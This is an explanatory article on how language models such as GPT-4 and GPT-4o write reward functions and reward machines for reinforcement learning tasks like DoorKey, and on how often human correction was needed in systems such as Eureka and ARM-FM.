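# How much human correction reward functions written by language models need

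## How does a language model write a reward function, and where do people come in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's rule for choosing actions, its policy, to maximize the total reward. The reward function is the code that computes the reward. People have usually written it by hand, and they find it hard. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% rated the rewards they had designed as suboptimal.

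Large language models can take over much of this writing. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using them. The model can write the reward function as code, which then runs without the model, or it can act as a reward model and score the agent's behaviour itself (or help to train a model that does). Most of what follows concerns code. A person can read code, find the faulty line and change it, which is much harder with a score from a neural network.

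### A key, a door and a goal

The example throughout is a small task called DoorKey. An agent on a grid must find a key, use it to unlock a door, and walk to a green goal square on the other side. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) lists six actions for the agent: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, and toggle, which operates the door. The environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it runs out of steps first. A reward given only on completion is called a sparse reward.

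Training maximises a discounted total, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Creus Castanver and colleagues use γ = 0.99 in their grid worlds. A reward of 1 at the goal is then worth about 0.82 to an agent 20 steps away and 0.13 to one 200 steps away, so the discount favours short routes.

The sparse reward states the task correctly and is a poor teacher. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. Before it sees any reward at all it must happen to walk to the key, pick it up, face the door, open it and cross to the goal. Until then every attempt scores 0, and training has nothing by which to prefer one attempt to another. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate payments to the sparse reward. A payment for an event that shows the agent is closer to the goal, such as picking up the key, is a progress signal.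 A shaped reward function for DoorKey can be this short:

```python
def reward_fn(env, state):
    reward = 0.0
    if holding_key(env) and not state["key"]:
        state["key"] = True
        reward += 0.2
    if door_is_open(env) and not state["door"]:
        state["door"] = True
        reward += 0.3
    if at_goal(env):
        reward += 1.0
    return reward
```

The `state` store lasts for one attempt, and both of its entries start as false. They ensure that the agent gets each bonus only once. Without them, it would get 0.2 for every step it held the key. An agent that earns every reward gets a total of 1.5 before discounting. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) includes a function that a language model actually wrote for the 8×8 version of the task. That function uses the same kind of flags, but also gives the agent 0.01 for every step it holds the key.

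### The writing loop

Eureka is a good example of how a language model writes a reward function, because Ma and colleagues published its algorithm and prompts in full. The system uses GPT-4 to search for the reward code R that makes F(A(R)) highest, given a sentence describing the task. Here A is the training algorithm, which turns a reward function into a policy, and F is a separate success metric that measures whether the policy did the task. In DoorKey, the obvious F is whether the agent reached the goal. For one of Eureka's simulated robot arms, F is 1 if a cabinet door is open past a set distance and 0 otherwise.

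The model receives a description of the task, which may be as brief as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the environment's source code with any reward code removed. A script cuts the source down to the part that computes the agent's observations, which keeps the prompt short while still showing the model the name of every variable it may use. The model also receives a fixed instruction to write executable Python that returns the total reward and a list of its named components. For the function above, the components would be the rewards for the key, the door and the goal.

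Eureka then draws 16 reward functions from the same prompt. Some of them will not run, but because the draws are independent, the chance that all of them fail shrinks quickly as their number grows. If half of all drafts crashed, all 16 would crash in about one round in 65,000. Eureka trains a policy once with each function that runs and scores that policy with the success metric. It then gives the model the best function of the round, a report on how its training went, and a request for an improved version, and the model writes another 16. Stopping after the model's first answer is called one-shot generation.

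Eureka runs five such rounds per search, and runs the search five times from scratch because one that starts badly may not recover. At 16 reward functions per round, that makes 400 per task. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. The prompt includes only the latest winning function and its report, so the model may repeat a proposal that failed two rounds earlier.

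Ma and colleagues call this report reward reflection, although a script produces it by filling in a template. At regular points during training, the script records the value of each reward component and of the success metric, then prints each series with its maximum, mean and minimum. After these figures comes fixed advice, which is to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero throughout; to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes, because training cannot optimise it as written; and to reduce any component that is far larger than the rest.

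The report includes each reward component because the success metric alone gives little information about what went wrong. Suppose a DoorKey agent learns to fetch the key and then gets stuck. Its success rate is zero, the same as if it had never moved. The component report would show the reward for the key rising to 0.2 while the reward for the door stays at zero, which indicates that the problem lies between fetching the key and opening the door.

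Eureka's logs include an example of such an edit, from a task to make a simulated humanoid run. One draft rewarded the exponential of forward speed plus the exponential of torso height. Over training, the speed term rose from about 1 to about 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. The model wrote that the height term had little effect. It divided speed by 5 and height by 10 inside the exponentials, and added a penalty for energy use. At the speed and height that had produced 204 and 3.3, the new terms would be roughly 3 and 1. No person took part, so this is an automated refinement, which is a revision that the model makes from training results or from another model's critique. From here on, "correction" means a change that a person makes or asks for.

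### Reward machines

The two flags in the ten-line function divide the task into stages, and the stage determines which rewards the agent can still receive. A reward machine makes these stages explicit. It has a set of events and a set of stages, with one stage marked as the start and one or more as final. One rule gives the next stage for each stage and event, and another gives the rewards. The machine also includes a labelling function, the code that inspects the environment to detect which event has just occurred.

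Creus Castanver and colleagues had GPT-4o write reward machines from task descriptions. Theirs for DoorKey has four stages, and these are its only moves between them:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent holds a key | Has key | +0.2 |
| Has key | A door is open | Door open | +0.3 |
| Has key | Agent no longer holds a key | No key | −0.2 |
| Door open | Agent stands on the goal | Finished | +1.0 |

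Anything else leaves the machine in its current stage and gives no reward. The ten-line function has nothing like the third row, so the agent keeps its 0.2 after dropping the key. The labelling code behind the table consists of four short functions. One checks whether the agent is holding a key, and another scans every square of the grid for an open door.

Training then adds the machine's rewards to the environment's own reward. The agent also needs to know the current stage, because the same action on the same square can earn a reward of 0.3 in one stage and nothing in another. To provide this information, Creus Castanver and colleagues have the model write an instruction for each stage and feed a numerical encoding of that text to the policy.

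All of this depends on the labelling code being right. *Reward Machines* (2020), a standard account of the method, assumes perfect event detectors but acknowledges that this is unrealistic in many real-world problems. The assumption causes few problems in a grid world, where the code can read the true state from the simulator. But a robot that has to recognise "holding the key" from a camera image will sometimes be wrong, so in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) the agent keeps a belief about which stage it is in.

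### What shaping can leave unchanged

Intermediate rewards carry a risk because the agent maximises the total, and the policy with the highest shaped reward may not be the one that does the task best. For example, an agent that received 0.2 for every time it picked up the key, with no penalty for dropping it, could pick up and drop the key until it ran out of steps.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state of the environment. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the payment

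γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The best policy under the shaped reward is then also the best policy under the original one. In the discounted sum of shaping rewards over a whole attempt, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the potential is zero when the attempt ends, the shaping adds exactly −Φ(first state) in total, whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

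In DoorKey, Φ could be 0 without the key, 0.2 with the key and 0.5 once the door is open, with γ still at 0.99. Picking up the key then gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Dropping it on the next step gives −0.2, or −0.198 after one step of discounting, so the two rewards cancel. Each step spent carrying the key gives −0.002. Attaching the potential to the stages of a reward machine, as here, is an established approach. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* sets the values to reward an agent for getting closer to the final stage.

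*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a constant can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

Neither the ten-line function nor the machine in the table has quite this form, because their rewards leave out γ and the small penalty for carrying the key. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their machines preserve the best policy anyway, as long as no loop of stages yields a net gain and the final reward exceeds anything an unfinished attempt can collect. The DoorKey machine meets both conditions if one ignores discounting, but with γ = 0.99 the claim looks slightly too strong. For example, two routes might open the door at the same step, with one reaching the key at step 5 and the goal at step 40, and the other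 reaching the key at step 15 and the goal at step 39. The second earns more under the sparse reward. Under the ten-line function, the first earns about 0.018 more for the key and about 0.007 less for the goal, so its total is higher. One wasted step hardly matters in a grid world, but a strict guarantee that the best policy stays the same requires the exact formula.

Even the exact guarantee covers only which policy is best, and doesn't ensure that training will find that policy. Potential-based shaping also doesn't correct the original reward, so if the sparse reward describes the wrong task, the shaped reward will too.

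### Where a person can enter

People shape the reward function before the model starts writing. They write the task description and decide which variables the environment code exposes, which limits what the function can reward. Descriptions can be carelessly written. Eureka used its benchmark's own wording where it could, and that wording gives the goal of a task named DoorCloseInward as "a closed door to be opened". Some systems need far more preparation. L2R, an earlier method that Ma and colleagues ran for comparison, requires a person to write a template for describing motions and a library of ready-made reward terms. A person can also supply a starting reward function. Eureka accepts a human-written function in place of the model's first-round output, trains an agent on it and revises it like any other draft.

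People can next step in after the code is written but before any agent trains on it. In ARM-FM, a second language model, the critic, reads each draft of the reward machine and lists faults, and the first model revises the draft. A person may approve the result, or may replace the critic in any round and type a comment, which the writing model receives along with all earlier drafts and critiques. This kind of correction takes some reading but no training. It suits faults that are visible in the draft, such as a missing row in the table above. It is harder to judge by reading whether 0.2 is the right size for a reward.

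After training, a person can watch the agent and say what looks wrong. Schoepp and colleagues describe Text2Reward, in which users without expertise do this and the model rewrites the reward function in response. Ma and colleagues tried a version of Eureka in which typed remarks replaced reward reflection. The first remark on their running humanoid was that "the learned behavior resembles forward squat jump". The model then added a reward for alternating the legs and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. Each remark requires a full training run. This version of Eureka generated one reward function per round instead of 16, presumably because somebody would otherwise have had to watch an agent trained on each one.

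The last place people come in is the success metric, which is easy to overlook because a person usually sets it before the loop begins. Eureka uses it to choose which of the 16 candidates survives each round and which function the search finally returns. The humanoid's metric measures only distance gained, so a squat jump scores as well as a run that covers the same distance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a metric may not match what people want, and that many open-ended tasks have none. Editing only the reward function leaves the metric unchanged, and if the metric rewards the wrong thing, further rounds of search will tend to find reward functions that score higher on it.

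## What goes wrong in the first draft?

A language model's first reward function may crash, or it may use names and numbers that do not exist in the environment or mean something else there. It may also run without errors but reward the wrong behaviour. Running the code exposes most crashes within seconds, but a mistake in what the function rewards may stay hidden until an agent has trained on it.

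### Code that crashes or misreads the environment

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) counted faults of the first kind by hand. They had GPT-4 write reward functions for 10 tasks in ManiSkill2, a simulator in which robots handle objects. For each task, GPT-4 wrote 10 functions from a prompt without a worked example (zero-shot) and 10 from a prompt with one verified reward function from a similar task (few-shot). It was not shown any error messages.

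| What the audit found | Zero-shot (of 100) | Few-shot (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses an attribute that belongs to another class | 6 | 4 |
| Invents an attribute that does not exist | 3 | 2 |
| Syntax error, or arrays of mismatched shape | 3 | 3 |
| Imports the wrong package function | 1 | 1 |
| Runs without error | 87 | 90 |

Xie and colleagues report an overall error rate of around 10% and say that 30% of the errors involved syntax or shape. That share fits the few-shot column, but in the zero-shot column it is 3 in 13, or 23%. In both columns, most of the errors came from picking the wrong name out of the environment's description. GPT-4 wrote Python well enough but was less reliable at identifying which object had which attribute, meaning a named property in the code such as the position of a gripper.

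The audit is out of date, since the model it tested is from March 2023. It also counted any function that ran as correct, whatever behaviour the function rewarded. Even then, people hardly needed to correct these errors. When Xie and colleagues ran each function and passed the error message back to GPT-4, the error rate fell from 10% to near zero.

That repair works only if the misreading causes a crash, and it doesn't always. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports two recurring mistakes about the interface in MiniGrid, the collection of small grid tasks that includes DoorKey. Some drafts look up information that the environment does not document. The one that the study prints in full reads its fields with a fallback value, as in `info.get("event_text", "")`. If the field does not exist, Python returns the fallback instead of crashing, so the condition for the bonus never holds and the agent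 never gets it. Other drafts misuse the action numbers. In MiniGrid, 0 means turn left and 2 means move forward, but a model may treat the numbers as compass directions and reward an agent for turning on the spot.

The prompt seems to matter a great deal. The drafts with these mistakes came from a prompt that only briefly summarized the interface. The researchers later wrote a fuller one, which listed all seven actions, the three layers of the agent's observation and every field the code could rely on. With the fuller prompt, every first draft and every final version passed an automated check for syntax errors, undocumented fields and invalid action numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 together wrote 156 functions, counting revisions, and none were rejected. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 29 attempts rejected, all of them revisions, mostly for breaches of format such as importing a forbidden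 module. Such a check may still pass a draft that uses a valid action number for the wrong action.

First drafts can also contain errors when the model has the environment's full source code. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) describes a simulation of 100 trucks that save fuel by driving in groups, called platoons. GPT-4o received the simulator's code, but in preliminary trials its drafts referred to variables that did not exist or used calculations that did not fit the task. This was partly because the code did not state plainly when trucks count as a platoon. In one scenario, they count only if they are in the same place and travelling at 75 km/h. The researchers supplied this background and had the model answer questions about the code before it drafted a reward function, which they say significantly reduced such errors.

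### Code that runs and teaches the wrong thing

Besides the mistakes about the interface, the audit in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* found one other recurring fault, reward flooding, and a rarer one. In reward flooding, repeated small rewards add up to more than the reward for finishing the task.

The clearest case comes from DoorKey-8×8, the version of the task on an 8×8 grid. One draft reward function gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. This reward had no connection to the key, the door or the goal, although the agent does have to move forward to reach the key. The trained agent walked in circles, collected a high total reward and solved the task in only about 5% of attempts. Reaching the goal earns a reward only once and ends the attempt, so the agent can't collect any more reward for walking. This is a small example of reward hacking, which means scoring high on the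 written reward while failing to do what its designer wanted. Someone who watched only the reward during training would have thought training was going well.

One line in an otherwise sensible function can also cause flooding. For example, the DoorKey draft described earlier gave the agent 0.01 for every step it spent holding the key. The agent reached 29% success in a trial run of 500 attempts. The researchers blamed the holding bonus for flooding, and also criticised a penalty late in each attempt for discouraging exploration.

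The rarer fault is weak shaping, where the bonuses are too small relative to the final reward to guide the agent. It is hard to diagnose because the resulting low reward and low success can also come from other training problems.

The audit is qualitative. It supports the claim that flooding and interface mistakes recur, but does not measure how often. The study also trained every agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and acknowledges that some of the failures may come from how the reward interacts with PPO.

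Its categories also don't cover every problem, such as a draft that leaves out something the agent needs. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the few-shot function for a door-opening task had no reward for the change in the door's position, and its agent learned more slowly than the zero-shot agent. But omissions can also help. The same function left out the last stage of the expert's reward, which was for steadying the door, and this made learning easier. The agent outperformed one trained on the expert's function, though it finished the task slightly differently.

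Other drafts include the right terms but combine them incorrectly, an error that checking for every relevant quantity would not catch. GPT-4's zero-shot functions tended to add up the rewards for approaching, grasping and lifting all at once, while the few-shot functions used conditions to separate the stages. Xie and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing every if-else condition from expert-written reward functions and keeping the terms. On three simple tasks, agents trained on the stripped functions did about as well as agents trained on GPT-4's zero-shot code, but on three harder tasks they failed.

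A draft can also include an objective that nobody set. In half of the truck scenarios, the only aim was to form platoons, regardless of delay. The researchers wrote "without considering time" into the task description to keep GPT-4o from dwelling on delay. A haulage company could plausibly want to reduce delay, so a reader who did not know the brief could easily have approved a reward term for it.

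### How well do first drafts train an agent?

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* compares first drafts with the environment's own unshaped reward and with a shaped reward that a person wrote and tuned. It covers 13 environments, nine from MiniGrid and four simulated bodies from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the first drafts from the shorter prompt. For each entry in the table below, the researchers trained 10 agents, each with a different random seed, which fixes the chance events in a training run. For the generated rewards, Haiku wrote a new function for each seed. The figures are average success rates over the last 100 attempts of training.

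| Task | What the agent must do | No shaping | First draft | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | Cross a room while avoiding lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | Key, door, goal | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | The same on a larger grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| UnlockPickup | Key, door, box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 18.9% |
| KeyCorridor | Find a way through a corridor with a locked room | 11.7% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
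| BlockedUnlockPickup | Move a ball, then key, door, box | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| FourRooms | Find the goal across several rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 17.7% |
| MultiRoom | Pass through six rooms | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ObstructedMaze | Find a hidden key past an obstruction | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.5% |
| Reacher | Touch a target with a two-jointed arm | 65.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | Move a robot's gripper to a target | 6.5% | 7.5% | 8.0% |

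In the other two environments, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the task is to run or hop forward. Neither task has a point at which it is done, and the default reward function already gives a reward at every step. In both environments, the study's results did not distinguish the first drafts from the default.

The low scores in the table all come from functions that ran without crashing. Before training, the researchers tested each function on dummy inputs and gave the model up to three more tries if the function failed.

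On DoorKey-8×8, the first drafts did far worse than the human-written reward, though far better than nothing. The comparison slightly favors the human version, because a person had tuned the sizes of its bonuses and the model had only one try. On all tasks except LavaGap and the two DoorKey tasks, the generated and human-written rewards scored within about three percentage points of each other, but on some of these tasks both failed.

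LavaGap is the more worrying result, because agents trained there with the generated rewards did 26 percentage points worse than agents with no shaping. The human-written reward made almost no difference, so shaping did not have to do harm. With 10 runs on each side, the 26-point gap is about 2.7 times its standard error. It is unlikely to be due to chance, although this comparison was not one of the study's 12 designated tests. The sparse reward may already teach LavaGap fairly well, so that a shaped reward has little room to improve performance and much more room to reduce it. FourRooms only partly fits this explanation, because the human-written reward also did worse than no shaping there.

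The figures in the table are for one model and one prompt. With the fuller prompt, Haiku's first drafts averaged 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8, Opus 5's 91.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 99.5%. It is also difficult to compare the table with results from other systems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces a common benchmark for these methods, notes that they are often hard to compare because they differ in implementation, the feedback they assume and the environments they use.

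### How much depends on which draft comes out?

The 10 runs on DoorKey-8×8 averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, close to the maximum possible on a scale from 0 to 100. Six runs at 97% and four at zero, for example, would give an average of 58% and a standard deviation of 50 points. The reported average is therefore probably closer to the share of agents that learned the task than to the performance of most individual agents.

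Each run had its own function and its own seed, so either could be responsible. The researchers first varied one at a time. When they trained 10 agents on a single function with different seeds, success had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. When they kept the seed and changed the function, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. This suggests that the function matters far more, but the result depends on which function and seed they held fixed. For instance, a very good function might work with any seed, while a mediocre one might work only with some.

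They therefore ran a crossed experiment on four environments, in which they trained each of five generated functions with each of the same five seeds. The 25 results form a grid, with a row for each function and a column for each seed. If only the function mattered, the numbers within a row would agree and the rows would differ. The estimated variance due to the function is

(MS_function − MS_residual) / 5.

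MS_function is five times the variance of the row averages. MS_residual measures the scatter that remains after allowing for the row and column averages. The formula subtracts it because the five row averages would differ by chance even if all the functions were equally good. The same calculation on the columns gives the variance due to the seed, and negative estimates count as zero. The residual also includes effects specific to particular pairings of function and seed, such as when a function works with some seeds and fails with others.

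| Environment | Due to the function | Due to the seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

The brackets are 95% intervals, which the researchers obtained by resampling the rows and columns. On DoorKey-8×8, differences between the functions the model wrote account for two-thirds of the variation even at the low end of the interval. The other rows support much weaker conclusions. The function's share looks smaller on the two continuous-control tasks, Reacher and Hopper, but with five functions and five seeds the intervals are very wide. Reacher's interval overlaps with the one for DoorKey-8×8, and the top of Hopper's (63%) is just below the bottom of DoorKey-8×8's (66%). KeyCorridor's interval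 runs from 0 to 90%, which rules out very little.

The 96% is also a share of the total variation, which can be small. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ten first drafts for DoorKey-8×8, written from the fuller prompt, had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

*Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024), which describes a method that improves the reward function and the policy together, also reports that functions generated from the same prompt may vary greatly, especially in the first round. On a simulated humanoid, every function in that round could be unworkable, and the researchers had to query the model again. Even a large batch of drafts, such as the 16 that Eureka generates per round, may therefore contain none that work. If only one draft in ten is usable, all 16 will fail in nearly one round out of five.

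Checking drafts is worthwhile when they vary widely in quality, because what a check finds about a function will still hold in later training runs. On DoorKey-8×8, an agent that fails has almost certainly trained on a bad function. Training again on the same function will probably fail, but correcting or replacing it can lead to success. If six drafts in ten work, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of three independent drafts works, but this helps only if a person or a test can identify it. When the researchers generated three functions and used short training runs to choose among them, success on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 92.3%.

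When the seed or the residual accounts for most of the variation, one disappointing run is much weaker evidence about the reward function. A person who watches a single agent fail may then rewrite a function that was fine. They would need to see several agents trained on it to know whether it needed changing. Sometimes the reward isn't the main obstacle. On Hopper, increasing training with the default reward from 1,000 attempts to 1,600 raised the agents' average score from 453 to 882, whereas using a generated reward function raised the score at 1,000 attempts only to 485.

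## How often do people have to step in?

Studies of generated reward functions rarely count the corrections that people make. Schoepp and colleagues write that three of the methods they survey extend to new tasks "with minimal human intervention", a phrase that doesn't specify how many corrections were needed. The most detailed record comes from ARM-FM, the system in which a language model writes reward machines. Creus Castanyer and colleagues, who published it in October 2025, listed where a person had intervened, environment by environment.

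### ARM-FM's log

GPT-4o drafts each reward machine, and the critic, a second language model, reviews the draft against a checklist. It looks for unnecessary stages, missing edge cases, progress that earns no reward, setbacks that carry no penalty, and reward sizes that would allow reward hacking. The critic then either approves the draft or lists fixes for GPT-4o to make. The labelling code is written and reviewed in the same way, using another pair of prompts. A person can replace the critic in any round. For each new task, the researchers change only a short statement of the mission and the details of the environment's interface.

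The log has seven rows. All the environments are grid worlds except Craftium and Meta-World. Craftium is a 3D world modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent must gather wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond. Meta-World is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm.

| Environment | Did a person intervene? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, all sizes | No | A person checked the machine after three rounds and found it correct |
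| UnlockPickup | Yes | The draft ignored the possibility that the agent drops the key, and a person asked for a move to cover it |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | No | The two models needed no help |
| KeyCorridor | Yes | The draft gave too few rewards along the way, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms |
| Craftium | No | The two models needed no help |
| XLand-MiniGrid, 1,000 tasks | No | A language model judged whether the machines were correct |
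| Meta-World, all tasks | Yes | The agent could get stuck, for example by grasping an object and not moving it, and a person changed the sizes of some rewards |

People therefore intervened in three of the seven rows. In UnlockPickup and KeyCorridor, they typed advice and GPT-4o rewrote the machine. In Meta-World, a person apparently edited the numbers directly and left the events unchanged.

The critic's checklist already covered a missing edge case, a lack of intermediate rewards and badly sized rewards, or something close to each. So people caught faults that the critic had instructions to find and either missed or failed to get fixed. The Meta-World fault would have been the hardest to find by reading the code. The loop between GPT-4o and the critic doesn't train an agent, so the critic couldn't see the robot arm grasp an object and stop.

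The log does not record how many comments there were, how long they took or who made them. A single typed sentence and an afternoon spent on a machine would each count as one intervention.

### How far to trust three in seven

The correction rate depends heavily on whether one counts reward machines or tasks, and on whether XLand-MiniGrid is included. Outside XLand-MiniGrid, the log covers six machines, and people corrected three of them. Those six machines served ten tasks, because Creus Castanyer and colleagues list five Meta-World tasks but print a single machine for them. Seven of the ten tasks depended on a corrected machine. Including the XLand-MiniGrid machines lowers the rate to 3 in 1,006 machines, or 0.3%.

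The lowest figure is the least informative, because nobody examined the XLand machines the way people examined some of the others. XLand-MiniGrid generates grid tasks by combining 14 kinds of goal with 11 kinds of rule, such as a rule that a pyramid placed near a square turns into a circle. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had several open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, rather than GPT-4o, write machines for the 1,000 tasks. Another Qwen model then scored the machines, the labelling code and the instructions for each stage. The larger models produced correct output much more reliably than the smaller ones, so a good deal of the smaller models' output was faulty. Nobody corrected it, because the aim was to measure the models.

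Agents were trained on only a few of these tasks. The main multi-task experiment used sets of one, three, five and ten tasks, with the set of ten containing all the others. The agent kept a high success rate on the ten tasks together, which is real evidence that those ten machines needed no correction. For nearly all of the remaining 990, the only evidence is the judge's assessment.

The DoorKey row also involved some human work. A person read the reward machine and approved it, which is logged as no intervention. Approval takes less work than correction, but it still requires somebody who knows the task, and people are not always good at it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a user study in which participants tried to pick reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. When they could see only the reward functions, 55% did no better than random choice. The study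 was small (its percentages are consistent with 11 participants), and a four-stage reward machine is easier to read than many reward functions. In DoorKey, the person was evidently right to approve the machine, since agents trained on it solved the task at every grid size.

It is less clear whether anyone read the Craftium machine closely. The printed version lists four stages but sends the agent to a fifth that isn't listed. It also attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to the starting stage, which the agent can leave only by collecting wood. Followed literally, this version would reward the agent only for wood. The trained agent did learn to gather all four materials in order, so the code that ran was probably different or looked up rewards by event alone. "No intervention" here therefore means that training succeeded, and doesn't show that the machine would have passed a careful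 review.

UnlockToUnlock is missing from the log, although it is one of ARM-FM's main results. In this task the agent needs a key to open a first door, behind which it finds the key to a second. It is one of three hard grid tasks, along with BlockedUnlockPickup and KeyCorridor, on which ARM-FM's agent came close to a perfect score and the alternatives made no progress. UnlockPickup is in the log but not among the training results. The two names may refer to the same task. In a proof, Creus Castanyer and colleagues say the UnlockPickup machine has a move for losing a yellow key, with a reward of −0.1 that cancels the +0.1 for picking it up, but the only machine they print with that move is the one for UnlockToUnlock. If the names were mixed up, the count of three is still correct, but BlockedUnlockPickup is the only one of the three hard tasks that was solved with no correction.

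Chance may also have affected the count. The log covers one machine per environment, and drafts from the same prompt can differ greatly. GPT-4o and its critic included a move for dropping the key in the machines for DoorKey and BlockedUnlockPickup without help, so they can handle this edge case, although they missed it once. A second attempt at the same six machines might have needed one correction or five. The six are not a random sample of tasks, but even if they were, three corrections in six would fit any true rate from about 12% to 88%.

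The log also omits work on the training settings. In Shelf-Place, a Meta-World task in which the robot arm puts a puck on a shelf, Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that the agent reached a high success rate only after "careful hyperparameter tuning". Hyperparameters are settings of the training algorithm, such as how quickly it updates the policy. Tuning them takes skilled work and can produce good results from a reward function that would otherwise look bad. Adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations also improved success in most of the Meta-World tasks.

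The log shows how often people stepped in, but not whether they had to, because Creus Castanyer and colleagues report no results from agents trained on the machines as GPT-4o first wrote them. Their additional experiments compare other exploration methods, run training for longer, test an image-based reward and separate the effect of the rewards from that of the stage instructions, but none measures the benefit of the corrections. In Meta-World, the description of the arm getting stuck suggests that somebody saw a failure during training. In UnlockPickup, the original machine might have worked well enough, since an agent that drops the key could still learn to pick it up again. Creus Castanyer and colleagues write that human checkers are not strictly required, although they can improve the result.

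### What people supplied to Eureka

Ma and colleagues make a much stronger claim for Eureka, which used GPT-4 in 2023. They say it reaches human-level reward design "without any task-specific prompt engineering or human intervention". They tested it on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the Isaac benchmark, in which robots walk, balance or handle objects. The other 20 came from Dexterity, in which a pair of robot hands does things such as opening a bottle or throwing an object from one hand to the other. For each task, they compared Eureka's reward function with the one the benchmark's researchers wrote. They report that Eureka's did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

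The 83% seems to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%.

The 52% is based on a normalised score,

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|.

Each term is the value of the success metric after training on that reward. A score of 1 means that Eureka's reward improved on the sparse reward by as much as the human-written one did, and a score of 2 means twice as much. A few tasks had extremely high scores, so Ma and colleagues limited every score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Even with this limit, a minority of tasks could account for the whole gain. If eight tasks scored 3 and the other 21 scored 1, the average improvement would be 55%.

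These results also come from the end of the search. The first batch of 16 reward functions did worse on average than the human-written rewards, which Eureka overtook in later rounds. When Ma and colleagues cut the training report down to the success metric alone, the average score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. No one commented on a draft during the benchmark, so the claim of no human intervention is fair in that sense.

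However, people had already done a good deal of work. They had written the environment code, from which GPT-4 learned what it could measure, and the task descriptions, some of which explain how to do the task. For example, GPT-4 did not have to work out a strategy for passing an object between two fixed hands, because the description explains that the first hand can neither touch the target nor roll the object across, so it has to throw it.

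Eureka chose among its drafts using a success metric, which probably did the most to replace a human corrector. For many tasks the metric is one line of code, but a person had to decide what to measure and how close was close enough. The metric can also make up for a bad task description. The description of DoorCloseInward gives the task as opening a closed door, but the metric appears to count a success when the two door handles are close together, as they would be with the doors shut. A reward function that followed this description would score badly and drop out of the search without anyone having to notice the mistake.

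The metric also gave Eureka an advantage in the comparison. Ma and colleagues chose the final function by the same measure they used to compare it with the human one, and the benchmark's researchers may not have fitted their rewards to that measure as closely. Training five new agents on the final function reduces the effect of luck in that choice but doesn't remove the advantage.

The training settings, by contrast, favored the human-written rewards. Eureka used PPO with settings that people had already tuned for each task to suit those rewards. It might have done even better with settings chosen for its own rewards.

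People had to plan the training for Eureka's best-known demonstration, which was outside the benchmark. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, which they say nobody had managed before. They split the training into two stages. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward function from Eureka. It then continued training with the same function on a fixed sequence of orientations that made up a full spin. Agents trained on only one of the stages could not complete a single spin. Splitting the training was human help specific to this task, although it did not change the reward function.

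### Who supplied what

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to train agents for a racing game without a success metric. Each round, GPT-4o wrote a batch of reward functions. A filter dropped those that conflicted with earlier judgements of which driving was better, and the researchers trained an agent with each of the rest. GPT-4.1 then chose the best agent by comparing them in pairs, using video and driving data. One of the researchers watched that agent and wrote a comment for the next round's prompt, so a person wrote only one comment per round, however many agents were trained.

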